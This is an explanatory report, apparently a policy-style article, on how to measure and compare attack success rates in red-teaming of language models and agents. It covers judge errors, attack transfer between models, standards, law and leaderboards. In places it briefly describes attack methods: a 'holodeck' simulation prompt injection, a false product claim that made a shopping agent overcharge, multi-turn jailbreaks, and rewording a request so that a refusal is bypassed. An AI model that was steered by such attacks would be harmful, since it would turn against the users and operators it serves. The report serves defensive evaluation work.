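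The published confidence intervals don't reflect differences between participants. For tool-use scenarios, the interval runs from 4.68% to 4.96%, about what 90,000 independent attempts would give. But the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of activity in the competition, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians measure the effect of such clustering with the design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance of an estimate:

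$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts by the same person, and *m* is the average number of attempts per person, weighted towards the most active people. If the top 50 made 88% of all attempts, *m* is at least about 4,200. Even if *ρ* were only 0.01, the variance would be about 43 times as large. The 95% interval for the competition's overall rate would widen from about 3.1–3.3% to 2.8–3.6%, and the intervals for individual models would widen too.

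Comparing competitions from different years is even harder because the participants change. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a redesigned arena and a $300,000 challenge meant to attract people of all backgrounds. Success rates may fall if more beginners take part, even if the models are no more secure.

One remedy is to have contestants submit programs instead of typing attacks themselves. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest whose organisers collected 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, then ran them on 21 held-back scenarios. This let the organisers decide which programs faced each other and how often. However, the contest used a single underlying model, and it tested the ideas people could turn into a program beforehand rather than what they might think of during an attack.

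### Replaying the attacks on every model

After the injection arena ended, its organisers made a fairer comparison by running the same 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. They chose at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Opus 4.5 again did best, failing against 2.5% of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done worst in the competition, failed against 45%, fewer than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%).

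These rates depend on which models the attacks had already broken. Of the attacks in the collection, 344 had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 had broken Opus 4.5, so the collection consists mostly of attacks that had beaten weaker models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Because only 44 attacks had broken Opus 4.5, each of their transfer rates is uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points either way, but the difference between the two directions is much larger.

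CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same one-way pattern. A tester with little time may therefore learn more by attacking the most robust model available first, then trying the successful attacks on the others. Attacks developed against a weak model may not work on a stronger one.

### Would a second team find the same failures?

Few if any published studies have given two human teams the same system and brief and compared their findings. The 2025 challenge offers some indirect evidence, because its top five participants apparently broke all the same combinations of model and behaviour, although the rules forbade them to share attacks during the contest. But that much agreement is inevitable when every combination can be broken, and it doesn't show whether they found the same weaknesses.

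The injection arena suggests that finding a particular attack can depend on one participant. Its most widely applicable attack told the agent that it was inside a simulation, like the "holodeck" in *Star Trek*, and gave it a fake control panel. Versions of this attack worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers grouped attacks by similar wording, and all 63 successful attacks in this group came from one participant, though others may have used the same idea in different words.

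Teams may also differ because of their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues tested this with a language model as the attacker. They took instructions from five exercises with human red teamers, rewrote them to name different harms in more or less detail, and generated 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them.

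Those two comparisons rest on only five original sets of instructions, so other differences between the sets could explain them. The evidence about detail is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied the level of detail. On the model GLM-5.2, for example, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but 5.3% when they named a specific harm, such as making the poison ricin. People might respond to instructions differently from a language model, but two teams with different briefs could still report different success rates for the same system.

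Even if two teams saw the same conversations, they might disagree about which attacks had succeeded. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers reassess 1,000 of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, agreement was low. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was highest for a simple yes-or-no verdict, at 0.55. The exercise had not defined "harmful", which probably made agreement harder.

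*STAR* (2024) describes a more structured approach. Organisers give red teamers instructions with set parameters so that the team covers the intended areas, and an arbitrator considers disagreements. Organisers also match raters to the groups targeted by hate speech or stereotypes. Matched raters were more sensitive to such content, so a team's membership can affect what it counts as a failure as well as what it finds.

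The bank could measure repeatability itself by hiring two teams that don't communicate. If the teams find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> distinct weaknesses, with *m* in common, a method that biologists use to count wild animals estimates the total as

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The estimated total is 20, of which the teams have found 16. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Both teams will probably try the same well-known tricks first, so their findings will overlap more than if they searched independently, and the true total is likely to be higher than 20.

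### Examples, surprises and reusable attacks

Human exercises are much better at showing that a weakness exists than at measuring how common it is. In Kaur's analysis, if a checking procedure wrongly confirms one finding in 100, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail in that way by about 100. Confirmation matters because many attacks in the injection arena, which tested each one only once during the competition, didn't work again when the organisers reran them.

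People can also find failures that the organisers hadn't planned for. The insulin trick didn't meet the rules of the 2025 challenge, but it showed that a false claim about a product could get an agent to charge ten times the usual price. A shop would want to know about that weakness, even though the trick shouldn't have counted towards the success rate.

Successful attacks can become test cases for later models. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the injection arena, but the organisers later ran the 2,679 saved attacks on it and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Selection could explain part of that gap, since 344 of the attacks were saved because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again on that model and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rates on the remaining attacks would be about 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model was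 more robust to these attacks.

The organisers gave each participating developer only the attacks on its own models and on open ones, to keep developers from training on the whole collection. They gave the full data to the British and American government institutes, and published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. Dziemian says Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios, which would supply attacks that developers haven't yet trained against.

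## What do standards and guidance require of a red-team test?

The bank could compare its two teams' reports more easily if both teams followed the same rules, but few such rules exist so far. The international standard for AI red teaming is unfinished, and several of NIST's documents on testing are still drafts. The finished documents either omit red teaming or describe the steps of an exercise without specifying how to count its results. Nearly all of these documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

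### The ISO/IEC series on testing AI

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish the 42119 series of standards on testing AI. Part 2, published in November 2025, adapts existing software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose their methods according to the risks (ISO/IEC, 2025).

A separate document, Part 7, will give guidance on red teaming any type of AI system, including how to choose risks and attacks, run an exercise and report the findings. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025 at stage 20.00, early in a process that ends with publication at stage 60. In August 2026 the German standards institute DIN still listed it as an approved ISO/IEC work item.

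Part 8 is narrower, covering systems that take in text and produce text, such as chatbots, but it may be stricter because its scope includes "requirements" as well as guidance. To claim conformity with an ISO/IEC document, a tester must meet its requirements but can ignore its guidance. SmartCitiesWorld reports that Singapore proposed Part 8 and that delegates discussed it in April 2026 at a meeting of more than 35 national standards bodies. According to ISO/IEC, a working group had prepared a draft by June.

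The proposal for Part 8 describes current methods as "fragmented" and aims for results that other people can reproduce and compare. But ISO/IEC plans a qualitative standard that sets no minimum number of prompts. Two testers might therefore both conform to it even if one sent a chatbot 50 independent attacks and the other sent 5,000. If every attack failed, the first test would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and the second with a rate of up to about 0.06%.

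The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model. It separates red teaming from benchmarking, which scores a system against criteria set in advance. By that definition, running a scanner with fixed prompts and a fixed judge is closer to benchmarking than to red teaming.

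Other bodies define red teaming differently. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as "third-party" evaluation, so the bank's own staff couldn't red team the bank's assistant. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future testing standard notes that some uses of the term in AI conflict with each other and with its use in other fields. A contract that requires "AI red teaming" without defining it could mean a scan, an internal exercise or an outside assessment.

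### NIST's drafts

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is more useful for a scan with fixed prompts, which has much the same form as a benchmark, than for an exercise in which people improvise. NIST expects to write further voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

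The draft addresses several of the statistical problems that affect attack success rates. Like NIST AI 800-3, it separates uncertainty due to chance in a model's replies from uncertainty due to the choice of questions. It encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions, and to qualify their claims. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. But it leaves the number of trials per question to the evaluator, who must balance uncertainty against cost.

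Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects to that last choice. The researchers had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. They argue that repetition should be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether a model always fails the same tasks, like system B earlier, or fails at random, like system A.

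Five runs may be enough for that purpose, but they are too few for many security tests. If an attack works on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is only about 10%. A tester who copied the Princeton protocol would usually record that attack as a failure.

NIST AI 200-2 is a broader draft framework, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own aims. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft in August, with comments due by 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation chooses "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The bank might start with the aim that no customer can see another's account, choose a scan and an expert exercise as its events, and then decide which records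 would show whether the assistant meets the aim.

Larry Marks, a risk consultant, describes the stages in more detail in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026). An organisation states its objectives, builds the assessment, carries it out and then questions the results. The draft doesn't list tests that every system must pass, so two banks could both complete a TEVV-Athlon with entirely different attacks, and their results wouldn't show which assistant was more secure.

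NIST's 2025 outline may eventually lead to an international standard. NIST plans to turn it into a "zero draft" for the American committee that works with ISO/IEC, after which other countries' experts could change it. In August 2026 NIST still listed the testing standard as a draft outline. The outline would have testers explain what they could and couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are and why they made their main choices. It gives testing only the model as an example of a badly chosen objective, because this leaves out the surrounding infrastructure and so doesn't measure the security of the whole system.

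### What the measurement institutes left out

In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed their first joint guidance on testing AI. The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is voluntary and covers automated evaluations of language models, mainly those that measure capabilities. It excludes red-team testing of safeguards, even when that testing can be automated, and the interpretation of results. The Australian government's summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), lists the same exclusions.

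The network chose automated evaluations because it expects new outside evaluators to run them first. It left out tests of agents because they raise extra methodological problems that other documents cover in more depth. The document gives no separate reason for leaving out red teaming or interpretation, and it doesn't say that the institutes consider red teaming too immature for common rules. The network says it may cover the excluded areas later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

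Red teamers can still borrow from the document, which recommends developing prompts and settings on one set of test items and reporting results on another. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. In red teaming, this separation keeps a tester from fitting an attack to the goals used to measure it. CAISI took the same precaution in its agent-hijacking experiment.

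That division can leave a security test with too few attack goals to rule out a low success rate. If the bank has 200 goals and uses 160 for tuning, only 40 remain for the test. If all 40 attacks fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 7%, compared with 1.5% if it had tested 200 and all had failed. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. The bank would do better to decide how low a rate it needs to rule out, reserve enough goals for that, and tune its attacks on the rest.

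The network also wants evaluators to check automated judges against human verdicts on a "representative sample". That is sensible for a capability test in which a model gets half the answers right, but if only 2% of attacks succeed, a random sample of 200 replies will contain about four real successes, and a judge that misses one will appear to miss a quarter of them. A security tester would do better to sample flagged and unflagged replies separately, as the bank's staff did earlier.

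Under the guidance, evaluators should run several trials per item and report confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty, but it sets no numbers for either. They should also keep full logs of both the model and the judge, and record whether safeguards were on and which jailbreaks they tried. The network considers it an open question how much of this an evaluator with a small budget can skip.

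### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) is the guide that applies most directly to the bank's exercise. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, released it on 20 October. The manual covers models, applications and agents, and divides the work into eight phases, from planning to remediation.

NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases when OWASP opened a draft for comment in July. At the bank, the team might first agree on objectives and limits, then probe the assistant to learn which model it uses and how it refuses requests. It would map every route by which an attacker could reach the assistant, including email and stored documents. Next it would attack, and check whether a successful attack can outlast the conversation, for instance by corrupting the assistant's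 memory. It would then determine what data or money an attacker could have obtained, score and report the findings, and turn each confirmed attack into a test that the bank can rerun after updates.

This method would help the bank test more than the chat window. It also includes attacks that the proposal for ISO/IEC's Part 8 leaves out, such as poisoning the training data. For the scoring phase, NeuralTrust names the attack success rate, recall, the false positive rate and pass@*k*, a measure of success within *k* attempts. These measures are a real improvement on a success rate alone, but a team would still have to choose *k* and decide how many human labels it needs to estimate the judge's errors.

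Japan's AI Safety Institute published a step-by-step red-teaming guide in 2024. According to the contents of its first version, testers try individual prompts, develop attack procedures and then attack the whole system. Like OWASP's phases, this order helps a team organise its work but doesn't determine what a success rate means.

### Process rules and measurement rules

The table compares the main documents. The entries for Parts 7 and 8 are based on the published scopes and the proposal, and the final texts may differ. The entries for OWASP's measures are based on the July draft.

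| Document | Status | Definition of success | Number of attempts | Judge's errors | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | In development | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | In development | Not mentioned | No minimum number of prompts | Not mentioned | Will cover analysis of results |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, voluntary | Depends on the benchmark | Evaluator chooses | Part of the choice of scoring method | Asks for it |
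| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, voluntary | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides |
| Institutes' best practice | Final, voluntary, excludes red teaming | Evaluator defines what to measure | Several, number left open | Check against human verdicts | Asks for it |
| OWASP manual | Version 1.0, voluntary | Team sets objectives | Names pass@*k* | Names recall and false positive rate | Asks for reproducible findings |

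A team could follow any of these documents and still choose its own success criterion and number of attempts. For example, two teams could both follow OWASP's phases and report success rates of 2% and 64% for system A, described earlier, because one made a single attempt per prompt and the other made 50.

### Where the law requires adversarial testing

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing only from the few companies that develop general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means models whose training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, these companies have had to evaluate their models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This requirement took effect before there was an international standard for red teaming, which ISO/IEC has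 yet to finish.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a red-team test, internal validity would mean that the recorded failures were real and not caused by, for example, an expired login. External validity would mean that the result holds outside the test, including against attackers who adapt. Reproducibility would mean that someone else could repeat the test and get a similar result.

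These conditions are hard for an attack success rate to meet. A scan with fixed prompts is easier to reproduce, but a human exercise may represent real attackers better, so a developer may need both and would have to explain what each contributes. The three conditions don't specify how many attempts to make or how accurate the judge must be.

The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide whether a person gets a loan. Their providers must test them against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and protect them against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act doesn't prescribe red teaming for this. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The bank's assistant probably falls outside both sets of duties if it only answers questions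 and makes payments that customers request. The underlying model's developer may have to test it, but those tests wouldn't cover the bank's own tools and filters.

### Outside assessors and what they may publish

Even a good standard would be of limited use to outsiders without access to the system. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR now had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

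OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

Redacting the text of a working jailbreak protects the public and takes little from most readers if the report still gives the number of attempts, the number of successes and the safeguards in place. If any of those is redacted, the result is much harder to interpret. A delay in publishing matters most when customers start using the model before the report appears. The agreed scope also matters, because finding no weakness in one area doesn't show that the others are safe.

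Canada's AI safety institute has proposed principles for deciding what evaluators should share. UK AISI summarises them as being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding details that would help attackers or let developers train on the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the institute's own post on ISED's site, addresses evaluators in general, including companies that test their own models. It therefore offers a common starting point, but contracts between developers and assessors still determine what is published.

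### Whether to set standards now

The main argument for early standards is that today's results are hard to compare. The 2025 agent challenge alone produced success rates of 3.5%, 12.7% and 100%, depending on how people counted. While there is no agreed definition of a success rate, each developer can truthfully publish whichever rate makes its product look best. According to ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 8, model developers and other companies increasingly want standard methods. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus that current evaluations fall short and that the gap needs closing promptly.

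The opposing argument is that a standard could make poor methods permanent. NIST wrote in its 2025 outline that the field was developing too fast for specific technical standards. If a regulator had required testing with AgentDojo's standard attack, GPT-5 Mini would have passed with no defence, even though it is vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

Marks, who has spent years assessing technology risks, warns that organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one when people make it a target. A required pass mark would give developers a reason to train against the official attacks and buyers a reason to stop asking about other attacks.

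These objections are much stronger against rules that fix the attacks or the pass mark than against rules about what to report. Testers could still use new attacks if they had to state the number of attempts per goal, the criterion of success and the judge's measured error rates. That requirement would have exposed the mismatch between one reply and 392 in the 2023 comparison of jailbreak methods. There is a good case for setting reporting rules now and letting testers choose the attacks.

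Reporting rules can also become outdated, though more slowly. For example, a 2023 rule might reasonably have required testers to count the queries sent to the target, but that count would now leave out the training that went into an attacker like GPT-Red.

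## How should the results of a scan or red-team exercise be read?

Until reporting rules like these exist, readers have to work out for themselves which conclusions a test supports. The table lists five common conclusions, ordered from easiest to hardest to support.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Do current methods usually provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| This failure exists | A reproducible example and an agreed rule that it breaks | Yes |
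| This version is worse than the last on the same test | The same attacks, settings and attempts, with the judge checked on both versions | Often, if people read the flagged replies |
| System A is safer than system B | All of that, plus goals that suit both systems and equally strong attackers | Only when the gap is large |
| Attack X is stronger than attack Y | The same goals and targets, equal effort, and the judge's errors for each attack | Seldom |
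| The system is secure | Evidence about attacks that nobody has tried | No |

### Showing that a failure exists

A few tests can show that a failure exists. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots refused at first but then gave the testers information that GAO judged viable for planning attacks, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. Four tests in two scenarios can't show how often this happens or which chatbot is weakest.

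People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic took both models offline for several weeks. During the dispute, the security expert Katie Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Fable had refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security issues but complied when the prompt was "fix this code". Some further manual steps followed. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. Someone who considers it a jailbreak could reply that an attacker with stolen code might use the fixes to find its flaws. More testing can't settle that disagreement, because both sides can accept the same transcript and still disagree about whether it shows a failure.

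### One report from start to finish

Suppose the bank's tester sends the same 1,000 prompts to two versions of the assistant. The judge flags 80 replies from version 1 and 50 from version 2. The tester reports that the attack success rate fell from 8% to 5% and concludes that version 2 is almost 40% more secure.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

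$$0.08-0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times 0.92}{1000}+\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{1000}},$$

or about 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points. (This treats the scans as separate samples. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would usually give a narrower interval.) But the interval applies to replies that the judge flagged, and the bank wants to know how many attacks worked.

Staff then check the judge's accuracy. It catches 90% of real successes on both versions, but it wrongly flags failed attacks as successes 4% of the time on version 1 and 1% on version 2. Perhaps version 1's refusals tend to describe the fraud, which the judge mistakes for help, while version 2 refuses in one line. Correcting for these errors gives the following estimates.

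| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies | 80 | 50 |
| Real successes among them | 42 | 40 |
| False alarms among them | 38 | 10 |
| Real successes that the judge missed | 5 | 5 |
| Corrected success rate | 4.7% | 4.5% |

The improvement has shrunk from 3 points to about 0.2, because nearly all of the 30 flags that disappeared were false alarms.

Version 2 may still be better, because the judge's error rates are also estimates. If the judge wrongly flagged 8 of 200 failed attacks on version 1 and 2 of 200 on version 2, that difference could be due to chance. If the true false positive rate were 2.5% for both versions, the corrected success rates would be 6.3% and 2.9%, and most of the reported improvement would be real. Given this uncertainty, version 2 could be anywhere from about 4 points better to about 4 points worse.

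The bank can narrow that range by having people read all 130 flagged replies. If they confirm 42 successes on version 1 and 40 on version 2, the difference is 0.2 points, with an interval from about −1.5 to 1.9. This count leaves out the few successes the judge missed.

Staff should also check which prompts succeeded. If 25 of them worked against both versions, version 2 fixed 17 failures and introduced 15. If any of those 15 let a customer pay from someone else's account, the bank shouldn't release version 2, whatever its overall rate.

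Suppose the tester now makes 20 attempts per prompt instead of one. People check the results and find that 12% of the prompts succeed at least once against version 1 and 31% against version 2. Version 2 is much weaker against a persistent attacker, even though the one-shot rates are nearly equal, because more of the prompts have some chance of working against it. Relying on the judge alone would make version 1 look weaker, because false flags accumulate over 20 attempts. If the false flags are independent, the judge would report about 61% for version 1 and 41% for version 2.

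Finally, the bank hires a specialist who pursues 20 goals and revises each attack after a refusal. In two days per version, the specialist achieves nine goals on version 1 and eight on version 2, including an unauthorised payment on each. These numbers are too small to rank the versions, and the specialist may have learned from version 1 before starting on version 2. But the bank now knows that a skilled attacker can get either version to send money without authorisation, which is a better reason to delay the release than any of the percentages.

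Real versions can also improve in one area and get worse in another. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biology jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues had found on Grok 4.3, but their random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall. They also limited replies to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) for Grok 4.3 and 30,000 for Grok 4.5. This probably made little difference, because they saw possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the lower limit.

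### Comparing systems and attacks

Which of two systems appears safer can depend on the kind of attack. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, tested 15 models with 2,006 single prompts each and also attacked them in longer conversations. Single prompts succeeded 3.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4. In conversations, the order reversed, and attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time against Opus and 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4.

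Neither ordering is certain, however. The 95% interval for the single-prompt difference runs from about −0.2 to 2.0 points. If each model took part in about 97 of the study's 1,456 conversations, the margin of error on the conversation difference is about 11 points either way. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is much clearer. It did worse than the other two models on both tests, and its rate rose from 18.1% on single prompts to 73.4% in conversations.

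Another approach is to measure how much an attack adds to a system's ordinary failure rate. MLCommons' *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* defines a "resilience gap", the share of acceptable replies without an attack minus the share under attack, with the same judges for both. If *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> are the true failure rates without and with the attack, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured gap is

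$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(a_1-a_0).$$

False positives therefore can't create a gap by themselves, though the judge's errors shrink a real one. But if the attack produces garbled replies that confuse the judge, the judge's error rates will change and the formula won't hold. A small gap can also be misleading. A system whose share of acceptable replies falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one whose share falls from 99% to 80%, but it is less safe in both conditions.

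Comparisons between attacks should also include the number of queries used, because many methods stop at the first success. Suppose attacks X and Y both reach 60% of the goals, but X stops after an average of 10 queries per goal while Y always uses 50, so X costs a fifth as much to run. A bank that looked only at the success rates might spend its defence budget equally on X and Y, although far more attackers could afford X. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* recommends reporting the median and 95th percentile of attempts to success, as well as the cost per success.

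### Release and purchase decisions

The UK AI Security Institute found every system it tested vulnerable to jailbreaks, so a developer that refused to release any model with a known jailbreak would probably release nothing. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Davies (2025) reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours to find, and one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. A developer deciding whether the biological safeguards are strong enough for release needs the first figure. An average of the two would be little use for any decision.

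Buyers can go wrong by applying a result to a configuration other than the one tested. VentureBeat describes Claude Opus 4.5 as having "complete resistance" to attacks in computer use. This was true in Anthropic's test when the model reasoned at length, but in standard mode the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 28.6%.

The article warns that results from different developers measure different things, and advises buyers to ask for success rates at 50 and 200 attempts. It also includes a more useful comparison from one Gray Swan benchmark, where single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% against GPT-5.1. Those figures are reasonable evidence about casual attackers who use similar attacks.

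Buyers cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak. Davies found that capability benchmark scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (*R*² = 0.097).

### The dispute over FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI published its leaderboard in July 2026, after sending the companies an unredacted report so they could correct factual errors. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results weren't a "comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Anthropic's models had done well, which the company credited to its sustained investment in safeguards.

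FAR.AI also says the test isn't comprehensive. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible. The disagreement is mainly about how much a poor result on such a test matters.

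Shah is right that the leaderboard leaves out part of what determines severity. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Outside experts also disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were. But these problems can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro had universal jailbreaks and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none, since all three models faced the same attacks and requests. The results are good evidence that Gemini's safeguards were weaker against these attacks in July 2026.

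The announcement goes beyond the technical report when it describes the conditions as "identical". In the first stage, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, while Gemini and Grok ran at a high one. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting probably put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best, at a disadvantage.

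A more serious overstatement is that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain, and FAR.AI found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The announcement also treats a higher price as a sign of a better-defended model. The price was $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for the top two models, over 240 times as much. But a random search needs about 16 combinations per universal jailbreak on Grok and at least about 330 on the top two, a ratio of about 21. Much of the remaining difference probably reflects what it costs to query each model. A developer that doubled its prices would make its model look better defended on this measure without changing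 its safeguards.

Grok did worse than Gemini in both searches, but how much worse depends on the search. Random combinations produced 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini (63 against 18), while the expert's combinations produced 1.7 times as many (385 against 231). Press coverage added the two searches together and reported totals of 448 and 249, which depend on FAR.AI's decision to run 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert ones. The leaderboard also can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, since neither search found a universal jailbreak on either model.

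FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet its minimum standard. That would be reasonable as one condition among several, because a model that fails has known weaknesses that competing models have largely fixed.

Other public rankings measure different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how likely each of 54 models is to break within one attempt. In November 2026, its rates for chemical misuse were 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can help compare how well the models resist a single attempt, but they don't show which would hold out longer under repeated attempts. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents readers from checking whether every item is harmful.

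Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to help people choose models. It combines four public tests with a new adversarial one, and scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A bank and a security research firm may value these very differently, so each should look at the separate results before the combined score.

### What to look for in a report

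Promptfoo lists nine questions to ask about a published attack success rate, and advises treating the rate as "directional, not comparable" if the paper doesn't answer them. A company that pays for a test needs much the same information:

1. Target configuration: the model version, system prompt, filters, tools and reasoning level, and whether customers will use the same setup.

2. Goals: what the attackers tried to achieve, and how often the plain requests succeed without any attack. If that rate is already high, the requests may be harmless or the judge may be wrong.

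3. Attempts: whether the rate counts attempts or goals, how many attempts each goal received, and whether testers stopped at the first success.

4. Judge: its true and false positive rates on this system and these attacks, and whether people read the replies it flagged.

5. Attacker effort: the attackers' skill, time, budget and preparation, and whether they could learn from refusals.

6. Uncertainty: a confidence interval, and whether it covers the choice of prompts and the judge's errors as well as chance in the replies.

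7. Raw records: every prompt, reply and verdict, in order, including the failures.

The company should put these items in the contract before the work starts. If the testers didn't save the failed attempts, for example, nobody can later work out the success rate for a different number of attempts.

### When a rough number is better than none

People often defend flawed success rates by saying that companies have to make decisions anyway, and a rough number is better than none. This is true when the gap between the options is much larger than any plausible error. In Scale's cyber-misuse test, for example, the worst model had a violation rate of 44% and the best two were under 1%, so a judge would have to be wrong about a very large share of the replies to reverse their order.

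A rough number is also useful if the bank knows whether it is too high or too low. If people have confirmed 40 successes in 1,000 attempts, the true number in that scan is at least 40, however many the judge missed, and that may be enough for the bank to postpone a release.

Staff can also use scores to decide where to look first, if they know which scores to trust. In the test of garak's default judges by Erez and colleagues, the judge for "Snowball" attacks matched the reference labels 99% of the time, but the one for "MalwareGen" matched them only 21% of the time. Staff could use the "Snowball" score without further review and have people or a better judge review the malware replies. For "Topic" attacks, no judge matched the reference labels more than 63% of the time. The researchers suggest that low accuracy from every judge may mean the definition of success is unclear, in which case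 the scanner's developers should refine the attack or remove it.

A rough number isn't good enough when the result is close to a limit. If the bank releases only versions with a success rate below 5%, the corrected rates of 4.7% and 4.5% don't show whether either version passes, so the bank should read more replies or run more tests before deciding.

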